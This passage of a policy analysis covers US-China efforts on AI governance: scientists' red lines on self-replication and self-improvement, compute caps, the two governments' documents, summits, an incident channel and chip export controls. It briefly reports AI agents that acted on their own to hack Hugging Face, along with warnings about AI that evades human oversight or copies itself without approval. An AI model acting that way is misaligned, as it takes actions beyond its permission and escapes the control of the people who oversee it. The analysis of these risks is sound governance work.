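He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive system responded automatically to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate within minutes. A hotline would let the first government explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts a hotline would work, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days.

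Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but the proposals suggest that agreement is easiest on preventing an accidental war, which a government can fear without believing in superintelligence. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, adds that both countries worry about terrorists or hackers using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the same two dangers the London scientists chose.

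### How much these signatures are worth

People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated have little reason to attend such meetings, and those who do attend can decline to sign. Some of the same people were also involved in document after document, so the half a dozen texts represent far fewer independent agreements. Bengio, Russell and Yao signed all five IDAIS statements, and all three sat with Zhang and Xue on the steering committee for Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a joint text on research priorities. Its contributors took part as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions.

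No signatory had to give anything up, either. Edelman says governments keep "total deniability", which he considers an advantage because experts can try out ideas that officials could not safely raise. Deniability also means Washington or Beijing can let an idea circulate for years without intending to accept it.

The Chinese participants seem to have had access to officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but does not name them. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not specify which AI risks they discussed.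 Two staff members of CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement.

Some of the Chinese experts have also helped build institutions at home. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of work by people active in international discussions. In July 2025 an official of China's main economic planning agency said the association's founders had government support. That same month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director took part in the Shanghai dialogue, published a risk framework with red lines on self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

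IDAIS mentions no comparable meetings with senior American officials in its accounts, so the statements are better evidence of what Beijing would tolerate than of what Washington would accept. A former vice minister and employees of a state academy would probably not have signed a text that the Chinese leadership strongly opposed, though letting them sign had almost no downside for Beijing.

In May 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, ministers at an AI summit in Seoul issued the government text that most closely matches an expert statement. They recognised that severe risks could come from AI systems that can evade human oversight, including by replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission". The Beijing statement also contains the words "without explicit human approval". Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the Seoul text, according to the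 Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) lists the United States among them.

The ministers may not have taken the idea from Beijing, since people who test AI systems were already using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". Their statement, which China did not sign, also went less far than the scientists' because it described a risk and did not ban anything.

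## What each government's own documents accept and reject

Governments commit themselves more by publishing a plan, a standard or a president's speech than by letting their experts sign a statement. Chinese officials have increasingly written about AI escaping human control in such texts. Both governments mostly want more compute.

### A comparison of 44 documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents, which they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. They left out international declarations to focus on how each country describes its priorities at home. They included company documents because large companies help write standards and advise officials.

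The researchers read each document line by line and labelled every relevant passage by the risk it discussed or the kind of rule it proposed, which produced 430 quotations. For each risk and each kind of rule, they graded the overlap between the two countries. A strong grade meant that nearly all the passages agreed, a moderate grade that they agreed in part but with important differences, and a weak grade that most reflected different understandings or priorities. Two of the researchers graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how often their separate grades matched, so the distinction between moderate and weak may be imprecise.

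The overlap was strongest on ordinary product quality. Both countries worry about unreliable systems and about users who cannot find out how a system reached its answer. Both also favor using AI to make AI safer, and bringing companies, academics and officials together to discuss it. Neither a compute cap nor a capability red line depends much on agreement on these points.

Self-replication came under "dangerous capabilities", which got a moderate grade, but that category also includes help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass persuasion. The two countries had most in common on weapons. On self-replication and evading human oversight, Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in Chinese documents but far more discussion in American ones. Self-replication was the first of the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had signed in Beijing a few weeks earlier.

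Compute appeared under two headings: restrictions on inputs (data and computing power), which got a weak grade, and licensing and registration (including compute thresholds), which got a moderate one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequences. In China, legal scholars had written draft laws under which a model might need registration or a licence depending on its abilities or training compute.

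The documents of 2024 therefore gave some support to a compute threshold and almost none to a cap. Biden's threshold was a hundred times MIRI's proposed cap, and a developer that exceeded it only had to report to the government. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that officials discuss testing and where red lines might go, and suggested compute thresholds as a subject for Track II talks.

Much of the American evidence is out of date. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Of the 241 Chinese quotations, 115 came from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which cannot speak for the Chinese government.

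In an earlier and looser study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) found people in both countries who worried about extreme risks. They searched for terms such as "existential risk" and kept only statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection can show that these views existed in both countries but not how common they were.

TC260, the official committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, told companies in a 2024 standard to treat models "with caution" if they could deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. Those are three of the abilities that worried the scientists in Beijing, but the wording still allows companies to build such models.

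Most of the American statements came from Congress or from people testifying to it. One Senate bill would have had the United States work on common AI standards with "like-minded countries", a phrase American politicians do not normally use for China.

### What Beijing has published since

China published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Two of its points are to speed up the construction of data centres, computing power and clean electricity around the world, and to remove barriers to technology. The point on safety includes risk testing, stricter management of riskier systems and the sharing of information about threats. The plan does not mention self-replication or self-improvement, and it sets no numeric limits.

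The plan does propose a "unified computing power standard system", so that different countries' infrastructure can work together. Governments that wanted to limit compute would also need an agreed way to measure it, so technical work of this kind could eventually help them. Nothing in the plan suggests that China intends this use.

Beijing's position on compute has not changed. In July 2026 its main economic planning agency and other departments issued a new plan for international cooperation on AI, partly to improve access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A Chinese negotiator who accepted a cap would have to explain it to the developing countries that Beijing has been promising more compute.

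Chinese officials have said more about loss of control. In September 2025 TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that the framework is not binding. It still matters because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful AI regulator, guided the work, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

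The first principle in an appendix to the framework is human control, which means people should keep the final decision at critical stages. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures are weaker than a capability red line. A company could satisfy this part of the framework by fitting an off switch to a system able to copy itself, whereas the Beijing scientists did not want anyone to build such a system.

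The framework also grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Training compute is not one of the three factors. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn this grading scheme into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does, so some of the framework may not stay voluntary for long.

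Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). He wrote that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Sheehan and Singer, however, think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, both in its statements and in practice. They also think the framework is mainly for Chinese agencies and companies and does not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

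President Xi's words carry more authority than any committee's. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries need laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". This was part of the second of his four points, none of which mentions self-replication, self-improvement, a red line or a limit on compute.

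Two of his other requests would make a deal harder. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, Beijing's usual description of American chip rules. He also encouraged open-source AI, which a ban on dangerous abilities would restrict.

### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

The starkest Chinese text appeared on November 16, 2026 in *Qiushi*, the journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee. It was the work of 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. (The name is Qing Yuan in Latin letters, and the title means roughly "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance".)

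Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warns that in an intelligence explosion, a period when AI very rapidly becomes more capable, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. It also describes advanced AI agents that already evolve by themselves and have abilities that ordinary tests cannot predict, which is close to naming self-improvement as a danger. Two years earlier, Wasil and Durgin had found the phrase "intelligence explosion" in a paper by computer scientists at Peking University, and it has since appeared in the Party's main journal.

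The essay's remedies are much less specific than its warning. Qing Yuan wants governments to draw safety red lines that nobody may cross, but does not say where. In the same sentence, Qing Yuan asks them to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and in the sentence before, defends each country's right to choose its own way of governing AI. Qing Yuan also recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and leaving harder ones until the countries trust each other more. That order is sensible for most diplomacy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that frontier models are already slipping out of control.

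The essay leans toward expanding compute. It calls for computing power for developing countries and complains that a few rich countries have 87 percent of the world's large models and 91 percent of venture investment in AI, figures it attributes to the World Bank. Freezing compute at existing levels would make that imbalance permanent.

The essay's authority is hard to judge. The Party's main journal would hardly print a warning about human survival that the leadership considered absurd, so the subject is at least acceptable in Beijing. But the byline lists no office for Qing Yuan, and an essay is neither a law nor an instruction to any ministry. The passages on human control and on overstretching national security have more authority because they repeat Xi's words almost exactly. Xi's four points do not include the intelligence explosion or the red lines, so the essay's discussion of them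 is better evidence of what Party writers may discuss than of what China has decided.

### Trump's refusal at the United Nations

American policy moved in the other direction after Trump returned to office. Siddiqui and colleagues expected him to keep export controls and remain somewhat willing to negotiate with China, but noticed that his officials avoided the word "safety". They quote Vice President JD Vance saying in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That July the administration published an AI Action Plan that aimed to speed up permits for data centres. China published its plan for building computing power faster three days later.

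The clearest American statement about international limits is Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026. Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump replied that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also ridiculed people who warn that AI will kill everyone, comparing them to those who warned about the climate.

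Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely and that the United States would continue to lead "safely and responsibly".

Several leaders of American AI companies had just called for a coordinated slowdown, and Xinhua reports that they were worried about AI self-improvement and loss of control. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI among them, and observes that Chinese technology executives stayed quiet. The American president rejected the idea of international control even though some of the executives whose companies it would restrict were asking to slow down.

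Trump's speech is more compatible with a red line than with a cap. He objected to global control, but an agreement between two countries isn't necessarily a globalist scheme, and his own government agreed that same month to open a dialogue on AI with China. He also objected to restricting growth, which a cap would do however many countries took part. A red line wouldn't restrict growth for now, but he mocked the fear that would give him a reason to want one.

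The two governments also disagree about where such rules should be written. Xi wants countries to recognise the important role of the United Nations. Framework 2.0 asks for global rules through the UN, the G20, BRICS (a group of emerging economies that includes China) and other bodies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Washington could accept the wording of a Chinese red line and still refuse to sign it in one of these bodies.

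### Two tests

A government document would support the strictest proposals only if it named self-replication or self-improvement as something to prevent, or accepted a numeric limit on compute.

| Text | On self-replication or self-improvement | On compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (US, 2023, rescinded) | Names self-replication as a risk | Reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP, no cap |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (China, 2025) | Names neither | No limit; wants computing power built faster |
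| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (China, 2025) | Warns of loss of human control; suggests circuit breakers | Not a factor in its risk grades |
| Xi's Shanghai speech (China, 2026) | Names neither in his four points; wants AI under human control | No limit in his four points |
| *Qiushi* essay (China, 2026) | Warns of self-evolving agents and an intelligence explosion | No limit; wants computing power for developing countries |
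| Trump's UN speech (US, 2026) | Ridicules predictions of catastrophe | Refuses to "stifle growth" |

The only number in the table is a reporting threshold that Washington has withdrawn, which supports the common view that compute caps are hard to agree on. The evidence for the other half of that view, about capability red lines, is weaker. Chinese texts have moved toward the scientists' concerns since 2024, but they call for human control in general and do not propose banning either ability. The American government has publicly moved away from those concerns, although its 2024 documents discussed self-replication far more than China's did.

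### Shared words with different meanings

Even where the texts match, the two governments may mean different things by the same words, most importantly "control". Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's control. In an introduction to a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, Halter likewise thinks the Party worries mostly about losing political control. If an AI system obeyed its owner perfectly but helped Chinese citizens organise a protest, an American safety researcher would consider it under human control, but Chen probably would not.

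"Red line" can also refer to different tests. The Chinese state academy CAICT tests AI models for hazardous chemistry. Siddiqui and colleagues found that it had filed this under "content security", near gambling and pornography, and later renamed the category to something like "bottom lines" or "red lines". A model crosses such a line by producing forbidden text. Biden's order addressed whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than the internet already did. A model that repeated a textbook could therefore fail the Chinese test but pass the American one.

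Part of the difficulty is translation. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Qing Yuan's essay uses it both in "safety red lines" and in the "national security" that it accuses other countries of overextending. Drafters would have to choose between the two meanings in an English text but not in a Chinese one.

"Registration" also refers to two different systems. Biden's order required companies to report models that used a great deal of compute, while China's registry covers algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much compute they need. If a treaty required each country to register its "most important" models, the two lists could have little in common.

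Vague words can help diplomats reach an agreement. Both governments could sign a promise of "human control" without changing anything, and their disagreement over what it means would surface when one accused the other of a breach. Self-replication is less ambiguous, because both would recognize a working copy of a model on another computer as a copy. They would argue about whether a person had approved it.

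Omissions are harder to interpret. Chinese officials may be silent about a compute cap because they would refuse one, or because no American government has ever proposed one to them. Public documents also don't show what a government would accept in exchange for something else. Beijing might be more open to a cap that came with easier access to American chips, but it would be unwise to say so publicly before negotiations start.

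American documents also go out of date quickly. Biden's reporting threshold lasted less than fifteen months. Beijing has good reason to ask whether the next president would keep anything Trump signed. The next president might also reverse Trump's refusal at the United Nations.

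## What the two governments have agreed in talks

Since late 2023, American and Chinese leaders have agreed to keep talking about AI, to warn each other about AI incidents and to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans. They have not agreed on any limit on the AI systems either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and both sides called it "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024). They issued no joint text. In its own summary, Washington raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After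 Trump Visit* describes the meeting as groundwork that produced no major agreement.

The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it had not taken place when Biden left office. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

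Biden and Xi produced the only substantive result of the Biden years in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The rule concerns how AI is used, and it probably still lets either country use AI to detect an incoming attack or plan a response, provided a human decides whether to launch.

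Washington gave up nothing by making the promise, because the Pentagon had already adopted a similar policy in 2022. The promise would be hard to check, since neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command systems. Biden and Xi made it anyway, so the two governments can make a promise they cannot verify if each expects to do what it promises anyway. They might also agree to ban AI systems that copy themselves without approval, since neither government wants such a system. A ban on self-improvement is less like the nuclear promise, because companies in both countries have strong commercial reasons to automate their research.

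### Beijing, May 2026

Trump discussed the subject with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not name any danger for the talks to address.

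According to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to establish a "protocol" to keep hackers and criminal groups from obtaining advanced models. The protocol would have governed who may use a model, but China's list of results from the next summit does not include it.

The rivalry intensified over the summer. On September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, and China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Around the same time, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later,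 he led the American side of the AI talks.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York on September 20. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the two sides had established the dialogue and might meet again in two months. He said the United States had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how this would work. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Beijing therefore apparently treats the Geneva talks as a separate series.

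Two days after Bessent made this proposal, Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations. On September 24, shortly before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" (his administration's name for all AI) "exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). A few hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control".

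The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Xi's remark as a sign that he was open to some boundaries. Roytburg is more sceptical, pointing out that Xi's words closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before and let Beijing look like the responsible party. But Xi had already used the phrase in Shanghai in July, so he was probably repeating his own policy. Trump's claim about China was partly right, because Xi asked for human control without proposing any limit on how much AI either country could build.

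The written result on AI is three sentences in item seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In them, the two governments establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", schedule the next exchange for November 2026, and provide for a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but the ministry lists it separately and does not connect it to AI.

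The White House published almost the same three sentences, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. In the American version, the next exchange would take place "by" November, and the term used throughout is "Super Intelligence (SI)". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use this term. The Chinese government's English text still uses "AI".

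The American term "super intelligence" could confuse anyone drafting a limit. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, which they want to ban, but the administration's term would include even a spam filter. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore isn't evidence that the governments are discussing the systems Scher and colleagues want to ban.

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). His ministry's list of eight results does not include the second promise. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology concluded in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

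### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the governments have agreed to build, but they have not published a definition of an incident. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. The agreed text uses only the phrase "AI incidents", and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" ones. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

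A hack in July 2026 shows why the definition matters. About 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers, including Chinese companies, share AI models. An official in Washington could reasonably have called this a matter for two private companies and the police, while an official in Beijing could have called it the kind of event the channel is for.

A system that copied itself onto computers without permission would raise the same problem. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as permission, which the Beijing scientists left open, before either could know whether it had to report such an incident. The channel would not forbid such a system, but it could lead officials to write the first shared definition of something a red line would forbid. They might find it easier to agree on a definition if the only consequence were a phone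 call.

They may also be reluctant to make that call. The country with the more capable systems will probably have more incidents to report, and its rival could learn something from each report about what those systems can do and how well their owners control them. For now, the reports would mostly come from the United States, which proposed the channel.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires both countries to admit that they share certain vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other. He thinks named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help each side work out the other's intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agrees that the channel would be easy to set up, but doubts that the two governments would use it well.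 Before the unanswered calls of the 2023 balloon incident, American officials had also been unable to reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Harjani also points out that the arrangement leaves out private companies. These companies run most of the systems that might cause an incident, so a government may learn of one late or not at all.

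### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York nine days before the next summit, Bessent set out what he wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Red lines would depend on such tests, but he did not mention exchanging information about data centres or large training runs, which a compute cap would require.

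Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington took further steps to restrict China's access to AI chips. In the Chinese government's account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's "security risks" and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It uses the Chinese word for "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI for Xi's, so Beijing attributes the American term to Trump but has not adopted it.

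Trump spoke more warmly about AI than he had in September. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that he said the leaders had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but offered no details. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, calls the guardrails "minimum" rather than "joint" and reports that the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it. Eight weeks earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He may have changed his mind, or he may count the incident channel as a guardrail, in which case he announced nothing new.

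The day after the summit, Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first rule is broader. It would apply even to a small drone choosing a target or a ship's defences shooting down a missile, where waiting for a human may take too long, while the second would apply only to something like launching an invasion. Bessent repeated the narrower rule later in the interview, so it is probably closer to what the leaders discussed.

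Neither version is in Xinhua's account of the meeting, which does not mention military decisions, and Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments put it in writing. If a future Chinese commander gave an AI system control of a large operation, Washington could cite only an American official's memory of a conversation as evidence of the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

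It is unclear whether the dialogue round planned for November took place. It had not yet happened on November 17, and by early December neither government appeared to have published an account of it. The two sides may have held the round as part of the Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had said would "advance" the dialogue. They may also have met quietly or missed the date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

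### How the results compare with the proposed limits

| Result | Who recorded it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Both governments, in separate summaries | Communication channel |
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Both governments | Rule on use |
| Agreement to hold an AI dialogue, May 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry | Communication channel |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Communication channel |
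| Joint prevention of misuse, September 2026 | Wang Yi | Rule on use, but with no content yet |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump, in a remark | Too vague to classify |
| AI "under human control", November 2026 | Chinese government, as Xi's view | Too vague to classify |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | Rule on use |

The table contains no compute cap, compute threshold or capability red line. The passages on AI that the two governments have published from these talks contain no compute figure and no ban on self-replication or self-improvement.

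The common view would predict this for compute caps. It fits less well with the claim that red lines are easy to agree on, because the two governments have had several chances to write down a simple one and haven't. But officials have held only two publicly confirmed rounds of talks, and nothing public shows that either side has proposed a red line to the other, so we can't tell from the record whether one would fail. The record does suggest that governments find rules on use easier to agree on than either kind of limit, since the only restriction both have put in writing is on using nuclear weapons.

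### Whether the talks could lead to a limit

Kyle Chan and Matt Sheehan both judge the dialogue by a modest standard. Chan values it as a sign of approval from Beijing's leaders, while Sheehan wants technical exchanges. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is close to what Sheehan wants. Xiao also wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition.

The record so far supports James Andrew Lewis's view that arms control is the wrong framework at this stage. If the dialogue works, incident reports and shared tests could ease the shortage of data he pointed to. The two countries' different views of the risks will be harder to overcome. In September Xi spoke of keeping AI under control while Trump spoke of leaving it alone, and Bessent still argues that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

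Others want the talks to produce restrictions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses two such proposals and concludes that both are too ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would aim for safety agreements that put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". His proposal comes closer than the other experts' to limiting what the countries may build, but a Chinese negotiator would question why only the American constraints have to be modest.

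Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines. His list covers AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models, and use by third parties such as terrorists. Most of these are in effect rules on how AI is used. A ban on stealing models, for example, would not limit how capable a developer could make them. Both governments could observe every red line on the list without restricting AI self-improvement.

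In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described to the UN Security Council a longer path, in which countries would begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system, the step that requires the least from either of them.

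The nuclear precedent gives this approach only limited support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn. The crisis probably led to both the hotline and the treaty, in which case an AI channel set up without a similar scare may not lead to further agreements.

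George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the talks would become substantive only after the two sides trusted each other, and that later meetings could take up harder subjects such as distillation and the use of AI as a weapon. He also said that Beijing sees Washington's wish to widen its lead as the main obstacle. Harjani expects companies in both countries to keep seeking an advantage whatever the diplomats arrange. If he is right, the dialogue could achieve everything the governments have written down so far and still do little to slow the competition.

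## What chip controls and AI spending show about compute caps

The United States and China kept making decisions about chips while their diplomats arranged talks about AI. They gave up sales, computing power and goodwill through those decisions, so the decisions are better evidence of what each government values than a summit statement is.

### American chip controls since 2022

The United States began by barring the Dutch company ASML in 2019 from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. In October 2022 it banned exports of high-end Nvidia processors, according to Asia Times (2026). A year later the Commerce Department closed loopholes in those rules. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) noted that the press expected updates at least annually. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports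 of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes another round of restrictions, which began in December 2024.

President Biden's last rule went much further. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, or to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Industry and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

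Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. After meeting Xi that autumn, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far more powerful processor. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had spent months lobbying for this, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

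In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions for H200 sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. The exporter had to show that the sales would not delay any American order, and its total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what it had shipped to American customers. Washington also had the chips sent through the United States so that it could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

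The arrangement lasted less than a year. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 and was no longer shipping any, but she gave no reason for the halt.

The day before, the Commerce Department had also moved to restrict remote access to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them, because the controls covered sales but not remote use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a significant amount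 of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, except exports to American companies' sites.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI talks. Washington issued the rule, its latest restriction on Chinese compute, on the day Trump left for Asia to see Xi.

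### Washington already counts compute

To decide what is "significant", the rule uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

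1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

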